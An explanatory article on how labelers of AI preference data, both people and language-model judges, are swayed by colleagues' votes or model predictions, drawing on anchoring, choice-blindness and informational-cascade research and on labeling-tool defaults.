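# How seeing other labelers' choices or a model's predictions changes preference labels

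## How preference labels are collected and what labelers can see

A preference label records which of two outputs from an AI system a labeler judged better. The labeler, also called an annotator or rater, is usually a paid person but sometimes a model. Companies collect these labels in bulk to train and test language models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Depending on the software and the team's habits, a labeler may see a colleague's choice or a model's prediction before answering, and labelers tend to shift their judgments toward what they see. Researchers have measured this effect mainly in group decisions, recommender systems and text labeling, and less often in preference labeling itself.

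Developers use most preference labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes its simplest form in four steps. First, labelers rank outputs. Second, developers combine the judgments where several people judged the same output. Third, they train a reward model, which can score any output. Fourth, they use the scores to adjust the language model so that it produces more high-scoring outputs. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains on the preference pairs without a reward model, so it depends on the labels just as much.

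### From votes to a score

A labeler's preferred answer only has to be better than the other answer in the pair, and both may be wrong. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual scales as a five-point scale, which runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers commonly reduce either scale to a binary signal before training. When they do, a labeler who changes a rating from "much better" to "slightly better" for the same answer after seeing a colleague's vote doesn't change the training data, but one who started near the middle may switch answers and reverse the label.

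Labelers can also rank more than two outputs at once. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

*Perspectives in Play* (2025) notes that machine learning developers most often take a majority vote when an item has several labels. The winning label becomes the "hard" label, a 0 or a 1, so a three-to-two split and a unanimous vote of five are recorded identically. An even number of labelers may produce no majority. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes a corpus with two expert labels per item, where the experts disagreed 50.1 percent of the time and a tie-breaking convention settled about half the items. Many preference datasets do not have the separate labels needed for a vote. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single labeler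 because of cost. PRISM, a public collection of rated conversations, has one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2, another public dataset, gives averaged scores without identifying the labelers.

The reward model turns these choices into numbers. It assigns a score r to each answer, and the standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

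The difference r_A - r_B is the log-odds that a labeler prefers A, or the logarithm of P/(1 - P). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 means about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 about 88 percent. Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice.

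*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the model of human judgement behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer has some value to the labeler. A separate random error, drawn from the Gumbel distribution (a standard choice in economic models of decision), is added to each value, and the labeler picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. The model has no term for a colleague's vote or a suggestion on the screen. If seeing either one moves labelers toward answer A, the fitted score of A rises as though A had been a better answer.

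### The independence assumption

Combining several labels of one item usually also relies on the assumption that the labels are independent given the item. This means that, once the item is fixed, one labeler's answer doesn't help predict another's. Labelers can still agree often, as long as they agree because of what they both read.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the exact benefit of collecting several independent labels. Suppose a share p of the population would prefer answer B, and a developer records one independent label from each of m randomly chosen labelers. The share of votes for B is then an unbiased estimate of p, with variance p(1 - p)/m. For p = 0.7, the typical error is about 20 percentage points with five labels and about 10 with twenty. The developer pays for more labels to get this reduction in error, which depends on the labels being independent.

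Majority votes on questions with a right answer also become more accurate when labelers answer independently. Coyne mentions "Condorcet-style reasoning", after the eighteenth-century theorem on juries, as a defence of the hard majority label for matters of fact. If each labeler is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the rest, the majority of three is right about 78 percent of the time and the majority of five about 84 percent. If the first of five labelers answers alone and the other four copy that answer, the vote is unanimous but right only 70 percent of the time, the same as one person.

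Developers seldom state how they collect preference labels or what labelers can see. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), mainstream reward modeling has relied widely and "unconsciously" on the assumption that human labels follow the preference model.

Labels can share errors even when each item has only one label and there is no second vote to copy. The training loss adds up comparisons across the whole dataset, so if one model suggests answers to every labeler, its errors can recur across thousands of items that look like separate evidence. A milder form of correlation affected the InstructGPT reward model, caused by reusing the same few answers in many pairs rather than by labelers influencing one another. When all the comparisons from the ranking tasks were shuffled into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping the comparisons for each prompt together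 in one training step fixed this. The number of rows in a preference dataset can therefore overstate how much information it contains.

### What may be on the screen, and when

A labeler deciding which of two answers better explains a tax rule might see one colleague's vote, a running tally ("four of five chose A"), or an average rating. The display might also show the voters' names, or that one of them is a senior reviewer. Comments and chat messages may include arguments as well as verdicts. A model might supply a predicted label (also called a model suggestion or pre-annotation), perhaps with a confidence of 92 percent or a written explanation. Or it might supply only the evidence it found, such as the relevant paragraph of the tax code. The labeler can check the two answers against that paragraph but can't do the same with a bare tally, whose weight depends on whether the people counted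 in it examined the answers for themselves.

The timing of what labelers see matters as much as its content. If a labeler sees another labeler's choice or a model's prediction before first answering an item, they never give an independent label for it, and nobody can later work out what they would have chosen alone. If they see it after their first answer and can then revise, the difference between the two answers measures the influence, provided that the software saves the first one. Even a first answer may not be fully independent, because advice about one item can affect how the labeler judges the next.

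For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, trained them, gave them detailed written instructions, and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. An answer about one difficult prompt could therefore influence how other labelers handled similar prompts later. The team said it had aligned the model partly to the researchers' own preferences, as expressed in the instructions and the chat, and called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect labels.

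It is hard to tell from the published figures how much the chat mattered. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for a second group who produced none of that data and took no screening test. These figures give no sign that the training labelers had become unusually uniform. However, OpenAI recruited the second group to see whether new people also liked the model's outputs, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the chat room.

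### Model help in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent pipeline in which labelers had help from models. The researchers built a set of reward models from 26 million curated preference pairs, only a small part of which humans checked. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, worked for about nine months at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. The researchers call the result human annotation, and the annotators did make the final decision, but the protocol let them consult a good deal of material first.

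For each pair, the annotator received five items written by language models: the type of task, whether the preference was objective or subjective, how controversial it was, what qualities a user would want in an answer, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Annotators could correct these items. They could also consult search engines, specialist models for mathematics or code, and general assistants including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They had to run a search for factual claims, and for code they had a language model run and check the program. They were not allowed to rely entirely on language models for the label.

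To save time on objective pairs, the team had language models judge each response "correct" or "incorrect" in batches beforehand, so annotators no longer had to query a model themselves. Annotators still read the response "in general". But when one response was marked "correct" and the other "incorrect", the marks nearly determined the preference, so annotators in effect saw a model's suggestion before giving their first answer.

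Liu and colleagues tested whether the help improved the labels by having the same annotators label three comparable subsets under different conditions and training a reward model on each. The starting benchmark score was 71.0. It rose by 0.4 points with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also saw the model-written attributes, and by 3.2 under the full protocol with external tools. The first two gains are too close to separate with confidence, because reward models trained on the three subsets beforehand already differed by up to 0.6 points. The full protocol's gain is much larger than that difference, but it is unclear whether it came from evidence the annotators checked or from verdicts they accepted, because the tools supplied both.

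In a second comparison, the team relabeled its human-verified pairs by several methods and counted how often each method matched the original labels. On objective pairs, people without model tools matched 81 percent of the time, and a combination of models and human curation matched 87 percent. On subjective pairs, the figures were 76 and 77 percent. Annotators with access to language models had produced the original labels, so the comparison favors methods that also use language models.

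Language models labeled the remaining pairs of this first stage, and they also saw other labelers' choices. The team put up to eight similar pairs with their human labels into each prompt to influence the models' labels.

### What labeling tools show by default

Few developers publish their interfaces for preference labeling. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. General-purpose labeling software is better documented. Vendors built much of it for marking up images and text, but its defaults give some idea of what labelers see unless someone changes the settings.

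Projects that collect several labels per item commonly hide labelers' work from one another by default. On RedBrick AI, labelers work "in the blind" and see only the images. Encord also hides colleagues' labels, but offers a "Show peer annotations" setting, which it recommends for consistency. With the setting on, nobody else can start an item until the first labeler has finished it, and everyone after that can see the first labeler's work, so only the first label is independent. According to V7's *The Consensus Stage*, only people with Worker-level permissions label blind, while Users and Admins can see what others in the same stage have done. Experts who are given User or Admin accounts may therefore see other people's labels, even if the team most wanted their independent view.

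What labelers can see in Label Studio, a tool from HumanSignal, depends on the edition. In the paid Enterprise edition, according to HumanSignal's *Project settings*, each task goes to one labeler by default, and labelers cannot see who else has worked on a task or how closely the labels agree. In the free Community Edition, all users can see all projects. A team can give each labeler a filtered view of the work, but according to Label Studio, this organizes tasks without fully isolating labelers.

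Other tools show labelers existing annotations by default. Robovision's *Hide annotations* describes a panel that lists every annotation on a sample, grouped by whether it came from the labeler, other labelers or the prediction tool. The labeler can hide any of them. *Copy or replace annotations*, also from Robovision, explains that a labeler can copy a colleague's or the model's annotations and edit the copy.

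Separate settings control whether labelers see a model's predictions. According to HumanSignal, when a Label Studio project shows predictions, the software copies them into each new annotation, so the labeler starts with an answer already filled in. Another setting hides predictions until the labeler draws a box around an area, so that people can look first "without being influenced by the model's predictions". This setting works on regions of an image or text, so it doesn't apply to a plain choice between A and B.

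Reviewers, by contrast, normally see every labeler's work. Labelbox shows them all the sets of labels on an item, with a green trophy beside the current consensus winner. In Encord's consensus projects, the reviewer compares the labelers' work and marks the best, and only the marked labels are exported for training. So even when labelers work in isolation, someone who has seen all their labels still chooses which ones reach the model.

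In Label Studio, a reviewer can also reject a label and return it to the labeler for revision, with a comment if the project requires one. By default, new projects do not return rejected work. A project can also score labelers by how often reviewers accept their work and pause those who fall below a threshold. This gives labelers a reason unrelated to the item to agree with the reviewer.

### Correction, teaching and replacement

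Labelers may change a label for different reasons. Suppose a labeler prefers the tidier of two programs, then switches after seeing it crash in a test. The labeler has corrected a mistake and could now defend the new choice without the test on screen. Or suppose a researcher explains in the chat that refusing a harmless request counts as unhelpful. The labeler has learned the instructions and will apply them to later items without a reminder. But a labeler may also choose A because A was already selected, and would have chosen B had B been selected, in which case the label doesn't reflect the labeler's own judgement.

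All of these produce the same entry in the dataset. To tell them apart, a researcher needs some items where the displayed answer is wrong, because a labeler who is checking the evidence will sometimes reject it. The researcher also needs later items with no displayed answer, where only the effect of teaching should remain.

Whether teaching labelers is desirable depends on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes labelers who extend the designers' own judgement to new cases from those who supply independent evidence or speak with some authority for the wider public. A researcher's ruling in a shared chat room helps the first kind of labeler do the job. But if the developer wants to learn what the public thinks of edge cases, labels that follow the ruling will reflect the researcher's view instead.

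## Anchoring: how a displayed judgement shifts a preference

Anchoring is the tendency to give an answer close to a value one has just seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. They had no good reason to use the number, since they could see that it came from a wheel. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual figures: people who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25 percent, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45 percent.

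The anchor a labeler sees is more likely to be a colleague's rating, the average rating so far, or a model's predicted label, and is rarely a random number. In group decisions, the first member to state a preference can act as the anchor for everyone else (Felfernig, Atas and colleagues, 2018, *Biases in Group Decisions*).

### Why people move toward an anchor

Psychologists disagree about how anchoring works. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues reviewed the main explanations in a paper for the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl). The disagreement matters in practice because the explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of a source that the labeler knows to be unreliable.

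Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A person starts from the displayed value, moves away from it, and stops too soon, usually at the first answer that seems acceptable. Suppose a labeler would accept any score from 3 to 5 for an essay on a seven-point scale. The labeler would come down from a displayed 7 and stop at 5, or go up from a displayed 1 and stop at 3. A warning about the source of the displayed score should make little difference, because a random starting point works in the same way as a good one. How far the displayed score shifts the label should depend on how unsure the labeler is, since someone who would accept only a 4 ends at 4 from either direction.

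Selective recall may also explain the shift. To decide whether the displayed answer could be right, a labeler looks for reasons that support it, and those reasons stay in mind afterwards. Someone who sees a vote for A may notice that A cites its sources and overlook that B is better organized. Under this explanation, a warning helps only if it stops the labeler from considering the displayed answer at all. That may be hard, since Strack and Mussweiler found that even implausible dates, 1215 and 1992, shifted people's estimates of the year Einstein first visited the United States.

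The displayed value may also serve as a hint. The labeler assumes that a colleague or a model had some basis for its answer and gives it some weight, which can be quite rational if the source is often right. If so, more reliable sources should cause larger shifts, and a source that the labeler knows to be random should have no effect. The wheel of fortune did have an effect, so hints can't be the whole explanation, but they could still account for much of the shift when the source is a colleague or a model.

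### Anchor weight and log-odds

A simple formula describes the effect on ratings:

final = (1 - w) × own + w × anchor

A labeler's "own" rating is the one they would give alone, and the "anchor" is the displayed rating. The anchor weight, w, is how far the labeler moves from their own rating toward the anchor, as a fraction of the distance between them. A weight of 0 means the labeler ignores the anchor, and 1 means they copy it. With w = 0.35, a labeler who would have given 3 stars alone gives 3.7 after seeing a 5.

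Researchers can estimate w by showing different anchors to comparable groups. The groups' own ratings should be the same on average, so w is the gap between their answers divided by the gap between their anchors. In the wheel of fortune experiment, w is 20 divided by 55, or about 0.36.

Adding labelers does not remove the error if they all see the same anchor. If their own ratings average 3, the displayed rating is 5 and w is 0.35, the final average is 3.7 however many labelers there are. The differences between labelers also shrink to 65 percent of their original size, so the labelers appear to agree more, although none of them knows more about the item.

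In a choice between two answers there is no distance to cover, so a different measure is needed. A convenient one is the log-odds, the same scale that the Bradley-Terry formula uses for the difference between two reward scores. An anchor that favors A adds an amount d to the log-odds of choosing A, and an anchor that favors B subtracts it:

log-odds of A with anchor = log-odds of A alone ± d

A labeler who prefers A with probability 0.55 has log-odds of 0.20. An anchor with d = 1.0 that favors A raises the log-odds to 1.20 and the probability to 0.77. If the anchor favors B, the log-odds fall to -0.80 and the probability to 0.31. If five such labelers judge independently and vote, the majority picks A 59 percent of the time with no anchor. If they all see the same anchor but otherwise judge independently, the majority picks A about 92 percent of the time when the anchor favors A and about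 18 percent when it favors B, even though the two answers haven't changed. A larger panel would make this worse, because a majority of many labelers who each choose A 31 percent of the time will almost always choose B.

The same anchor distorts labels mainly on close pairs, and much less when labelers clearly prefer one option. A labeler who prefers A with probability 0.95 still chooses it 87 percent of the time when the anchor favors B, and a majority of five such labelers picks A about 98 percent of the time.

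When labelers score each answer before choosing, a displayed rating can change their choice. Suppose a labeler would give A 4.0 stars and B 3.5. If the screen shows 5 stars next to B and nothing next to A, a weight of 0.35 on the displayed rating raises the labeler's score for B to just over 4.0, and they choose B. If they would have given A 4.5 stars, they would still have chosen A.

### Experiments with predicted ratings

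The most useful measurements of w in matters of taste come from experiments with recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like a film or a joke. These experiments resemble labeling with a model's score on the screen, because the user's rating has no right answer and the predicted rating is a model's judgment. However, participants rated single items by their own taste, whereas labelers compare two texts and follow written instructions.

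Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked users to re-rate films. Users who saw no prediction gave ratings highly consistent with their earlier ones. Some users saw a "predicted" rating one point above or below their original rating, and their new ratings moved in the same direction. Users rated toward both accurate and inaccurate predictions, although they could also detect the manipulation. Users had seen the films some time before, so the altered predictions may have influenced them partly because their memories were uncertain.

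In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) avoided the problem of memory by having people rate things they had just experienced. They ran three laboratory experiments, and the figures from these appear in the 2011 workshop paper.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a situation comedy they had not seen and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. A control group saw no predicted rating and gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. The others saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. When the prediction came before the episode, the average rating was 2.78 among people shown 1.5 and 3.48 among people shown 4.5.

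Some participants saw the prediction only after watching, just before giving their rating. Their averages were 2.88 and 3.43, and the difference between the two timings was far from significant. If the prediction had worked by changing how people experienced the episode, showing it afterwards should have weakened the effect. The researchers concluded that anchoring probably happens while people are forming their response. For preference labeling, this suggests that a colleague's vote can still anchor a labeler who sees it after reading both answers but before choosing.

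The researchers also tested the effect of perceived reliability by telling some participants that the system was "in its early stages of development" and its prediction was tentative. These participants' ratings averaged 2.83 stars with the low anchor and 3.08 with the high one. The gap shrank from 0.70 stars to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that anchoring in ratings is not purely a matter of numbers, which fits the idea that people use predictions as hints. The support is modest, though, because chance could explain the 0.45-star difference between the two gaps. With about 30 people per group, that difference has a standard error of roughly 0.35. It would be unwise to rely on a label such as "experimental model" to make a displayed prediction harmless.

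The second experiment used a working recommender system to predict how each of 197 people would rate a show they had not seen. The researchers displayed the unaltered prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. They then measured the "rating drift", which is the person's rating minus the unaltered prediction. The drift averaged 0.40 with the raised prediction and -0.12 with the lowered one. With the unaltered prediction it averaged 0.13, almost the same as the 0.14 with no prediction, as the formula implies when the anchor is close to the rating people would have given anyway.

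In the third experiment, 61 people first rated 50 jokes so that the system could learn their taste. They then rated 40 more with predictions displayed. The researchers left ten of these predictions alone and altered the other thirty by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 stars in either direction. Since each person saw every size of alteration, this experiment gives the best evidence on how the effect grows with distance:

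| Alteration to the prediction (stars) | Average rating drift (stars) |
|---|---|
| -1.5 | -0.53 |
| -1.0 | -0.41 |
| -0.5 | -0.23 |
| 0 | -0.20 |
| +0.5 | 0.07 |
| +1.0 | 0.28 |
| +1.5 | 0.53 |

Drift increases almost linearly with alteration, by about 0.35 stars for each star of alteration. That slope is the anchor weight. People varied considerably in how closely they followed the predictions, and some barely used them. The correlation between alteration and drift averaged 0.37 but ranged from -0.27 for one participant to 0.87 for another.

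The same calculation for the other experiments, from the published averages, gives a range of weights:

| Experiment | Gap between anchors | Gap between answers | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune | 55 points | 20 points | 0.36 |
| Comedy episode, prediction before viewing | 3.0 stars | 0.70 stars | 0.23 |
| Comedy episode, prediction after viewing | 3.0 stars | 0.55 stars | 0.18 |
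| Comedy episode, "tentative" prediction | 3.0 stars | 0.25 stars | 0.08 |
| Television shows, real recommender | 3.0 stars | 0.52 stars | 0.17 |
| Jokes, real recommender | 3.0 stars | 1.06 stars | 0.35 |

It is unclear why the weight was twice as high for jokes as for television. The participants had rated 50 jokes before they saw any predictions, so they may have trusted the system more, or they may have cared less about each joke. No single value of w carries over to preference labeling, so a team that wants to know its own value would have to measure it.

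The format of the prediction matters too. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of displaying a predicted rating and found that graphical displays biased people less than numbers did, though no design removed the bias. Part of the reason was scale compatibility, which means that people are more influenced by a prediction on the same scale as their answer. A displayed vote for "A" is already in the format a preference labeler has to use. Felfernig and colleagues recommend leaving other users' ratings off the screen while someone is rating an item.

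### Preferences formed while answering

An anchor has more influence when a labeler has no firm preference between two AI outputs. Labelers usually haven't seen either output before and may never have thought about the question. For example, someone might compare two replies to a person who has just lost a job, one warm and vague and the other brisk and practical. The labeler has to decide on the spot how much warmth matters.

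In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (April 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues drew on sixty years of survey research to argue that many preference labels do not record a stable preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers to several of them were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases people do have relevant values but form the preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The political scientist John Zaller described this as sampling from a store of considerations, so a different sample can produce a different answer.

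Zaller's description fits well with selective recall. Seeing a vote for the warm reply could remind the labeler of the person's distress, and seeing a vote for the practical one could remind them that the person needs a new job. Either way, the labeler would be reporting a real consideration, but the displayed vote would have influenced which one.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one answer is clearly better, and less stable where the task concerns harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They also accept that an unstable preference can carry information. If someone chooses A in 75 percent of contexts, it is reasonable to record a weak preference for A and train on it. Instability is a problem when the choice varies with something the model should not learn, such as the wording of the question or the order of the answers. Another labeler's vote on the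 screen is the same kind of influence, since it is not a property of either answer.

One study examined two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, to show that inconsistent ratings affect results. Removing the annotators with the most inconsistent ratings changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These changes are large, but they do not show that 18.6 percent of the original verdicts were wrong, because removing annotators also changes whose values the majority represents, and a smaller panel can reach a different verdict by chance.

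### Choice blindness in preference labeling

People may not notice when someone misreports a preference they have just expressed. In the original "choice blindness" experiments, participants looked at photos of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The researchers then secretly handed them the other photo and asked for their reasons. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

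*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) applied this method to preference labeling. Fifty people recruited online read a conversation, compared two AI responses side by side, chose the better one, and then justified their choice on a separate page. In a fifth of the trials, four per person, the justification page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to detect 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

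When the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star", one participant chose a response that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The justification page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". In other cases, participants gave reasons that still matched their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about it even though they didn't object to the swap. 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine of them described it afterwards but hadn't reported any swap when it happened.

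The 91 percent figure doesn't mean that 91 percent of preferences are unstable, because Wu did not ask participants to choose again with both responses in view. The page showed only one response, without its original A or B label, and a person who has read many unfamiliar texts can forget which one they picked. Some participants may have noticed and thought the software was faulty. An ordinary labeling system also records the first choice, which was the participant's own.

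The result still bears on anchoring, since a false statement about one's own choice is a displayed judgment from an apparently trustworthy source. People accepted the statement and found reasons for it, much as the selective recall account would suggest. Wu cites earlier work in which such swaps had lasting effects. People's later choices between faces followed the manipulated ones, and reversing their recorded political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. The effect is therefore most relevant to projects in which labelers see a record of earlier answers and can revise them. It also makes a written justification poor evidence that the labeler reached the judgment independently.

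### When the labeler is a language model

Developers often use language models as labelers, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". In many systems, the model's prompt includes the results of earlier evaluations.

Wu gave fifteen models a version of the choice-blindness test. Each model chose between two responses, and the next message thanked it for choosing the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six did so in 4 to 33 percent. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier answer and the reasons for it were still in the conversation. When Wu limited the first answer to a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, although six models still rejected nearly every false statement. Models were also more likely to accept the false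 statement when their original preference was weak, as the log-odds formula predicts.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested anchoring by earlier scores more directly in August 2026. They asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. In the baseline condition, the models saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the anchored condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision, gave an attempt number, and reported a "prior score" that the researchers drew at random from below 4. They made 192,000 calls across the experiment.

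Scores fell for all eight models, and for seven of them the 95 percent interval excluded zero. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, but Llama-3.3-70B's fell by only 0.03 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.01. Small shifts near the threshold changed many decisions. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The effect was weakest in code review. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer judges may respond differently.

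The random scores contained no information about the texts, but the judge could not tell this from the prompt. In a real workflow, a low score for an earlier draft would be some evidence about the revision, so a judge could reasonably use it. In a third condition, the prompt described the text as a revision but gave no attempt number or prior score, and scores were generally higher than in the anchored condition. Since the anchored prompt added both details, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the prior score.

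Models do not always seem to follow the straight line seen with jokes. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 at baseline and 4.36 when the prompt included a prior score. The probability that its score began with the digit 5 fell from 0.93 to almost zero, and a first digit of 4 became nearly certain. This shift in the first digit was almost the same across low prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9. But on a summarization task, the same model's score rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the prior score, within the range of anchor weights for people.

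The researchers also tested categorical labels, which are closer to preference choices, using 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes of compliance with the rules. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these mistakes when it did not see the wrong label, but only 11.3 percent when the prompt included it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers chose a wrong label at random and displayed it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent, and it chose the displayed label 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 11.4 percent when it did not see that label. Displaying the wrong label shifted the log-odds by about 0.6 for these messages and about 0.8 for the classifier's original mistakes, not far below the 1.0 in the example of the five labelers.

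Telling the model to ignore the earlier result had mixed effects. With a warning in the prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages was the same with and without the wrong label. On the summarization task, the same kind of warning stopped the score from varying with the prior score, but the average still fell by 0.46 points, slightly more than the 0.43 without a warning. Asking the model to reason step by step before scoring increased the drop to 0.63 points. If the judge doesn't need the earlier score, leaving it out of the prompt is a more direct fix.

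## Learning from earlier labels and copying them

Labelers often have good reason to take a colleague's vote as a hint. If they are deciding which of two answers describes a drug interaction correctly, the colleague may know more pharmacology or have noticed an error. Psychologists call it informational influence when people follow others because they treat others' choices as evidence about the right answer. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found in 1955 that people are more open to this influence when they doubt their own judgment.

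Learning from colleagues in this way can make each label more accurate, but the labels are then no longer independent. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, showed that people who sensibly take earlier decisions into account can end up copying others instead of using their own information, and that the outcome is inefficient. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, reached a similar conclusion with a simple model of choices between two options, which is easy to apply to labeling.

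### How a cascade starts

Suppose one of two answers, A or B, is better, and each is equally likely to be. Labelers vote in turn. Each reads the item and forms a private view that is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each also sees all the earlier votes, but not the reasons for them. Each labeler then votes for the answer that is more likely to be better, given their private view and the earlier votes, and tosses a coin if the chances are even.

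The first labeler has only a private view and votes for it. The second labeler can infer the first one's view from that vote. If it matches their own, they vote the same way. If it doesn't, the two views cancel out because they are equally reliable, so the second labeler picks at random.

Now suppose both have voted for A. The first vote makes the odds 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, in favor of A. The second vote is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. After a first vote for A, the second labeler votes for A 85 percent of the time if A is better (70 percent from a correct view, plus half of the other 30 percent from the coin toss) and 65 percent of the time if B is better. The second vote therefore multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, bringing them to 3.05 to 1.

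A third labeler who privately favors B has to divide those odds by 2.33, which leaves 1.31 to 1, or a 57 percent chance that A is better. The third labeler should therefore vote for A despite thinking B looked better. The fourth labeler can work out that the third would have voted for A in any case, so the third vote carries no information. The fourth labeler is then in the same position as the third and should also vote for A, as should every labeler after that. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. It can happen even if labelers see only a running tally of the votes.

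If the first two labelers split, their votes cancel out and the third starts afresh. The probabilities after two labelers are:

- correct cascade: 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595
- wrong cascade: 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195
- no cascade yet: 0.21

Each further pair of labelers has the same chances, so a cascade almost always starts within a few votes. In the long run the share of wrong cascades is 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent, however many labelers the developer adds. Independent votes behave very differently:

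| Number of labelers | Majority wrong, independent votes | Majority wrong, votes in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 26% |
| 5 | 16% | 25% |
| 11 | 8% | 25% |
| 21 | 3% | 25% |

Copying helps individual labelers. The first is right 70 percent of the time and the fifth about 75 percent, because the fifth has usually followed two votes that agreed. A developer who checked each labeler against known answers would find that showing them earlier votes had made them more accurate, even though the accuracy of the five labelers' majority vote had dropped from 84 percent to 75 percent.

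### What can break a cascade

A unanimous run of a hundred votes in this model provides no more evidence than its first two, so modest new evidence can overturn it. A labeler whose private view is right 80 percent of the time, and who favors B, should vote for B even after a hundred votes for A. To do so, the labeler has to realize that the others were copying. Someone who treated just ten votes for A as independent judgments would put the odds for A at nearly 5,000 to 1 and vote for A too.

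The order of the labelers therefore matters. If the first labeler is known to be slightly better than the rest, say right 75 percent of the time against their 70, the second copies the first and so does everyone else, which makes the panel as accurate as its first member. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least accurate people to decide first and the most accurate last, because someone with better information can break a wrong cascade. By this reasoning, a tool that shows everyone the first labeler's work, as Encord's optional setting does, would do the most harm when a respected expert goes first. Bikhchandani and colleagues also note in the same paper that a group may do better if the first several choices stay hidden until all of them have been made.

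Cascades also depend on votes revealing little about the evidence behind them. If labelers could see one another's private evidence, contrary evidence would keep accumulating even during a run of wrong votes and would eventually correct the group. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that behavior generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range. A choice between A and B doesn't show whether the labeler was nearly certain or nearly indifferent, so a finely graded rating should give later labelers more information.

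The model simplifies real labeling by assuming that labelers know how accurate everyone is and ignore their own view completely as soon as the earlier labels outweigh it. Experiments can show how much people actually copy earlier labels.

### Voting in turn on factual questions

Frey and van de Rijt ran the closest test in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (2020). They asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes is larger or which of two paintings is a van Gogh. The European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020) describes laboratory groups of 10 to 14 people who each answered 30 questions. Some participants could see how often earlier participants had chosen each answer, and others could not.

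The main comparison used the 25 questions that most people got right on their own. Over eight sessions, independent participants produced a correct majority 179 times out of 200, compared with 160 for those who saw the tally. The share of questions without a correct majority rose from about 10 to 20 percent. Independent voting did better in seven sessions and tied in the other. Yet people who saw the tally gave more accurate individual answers, as the cascade model predicts.

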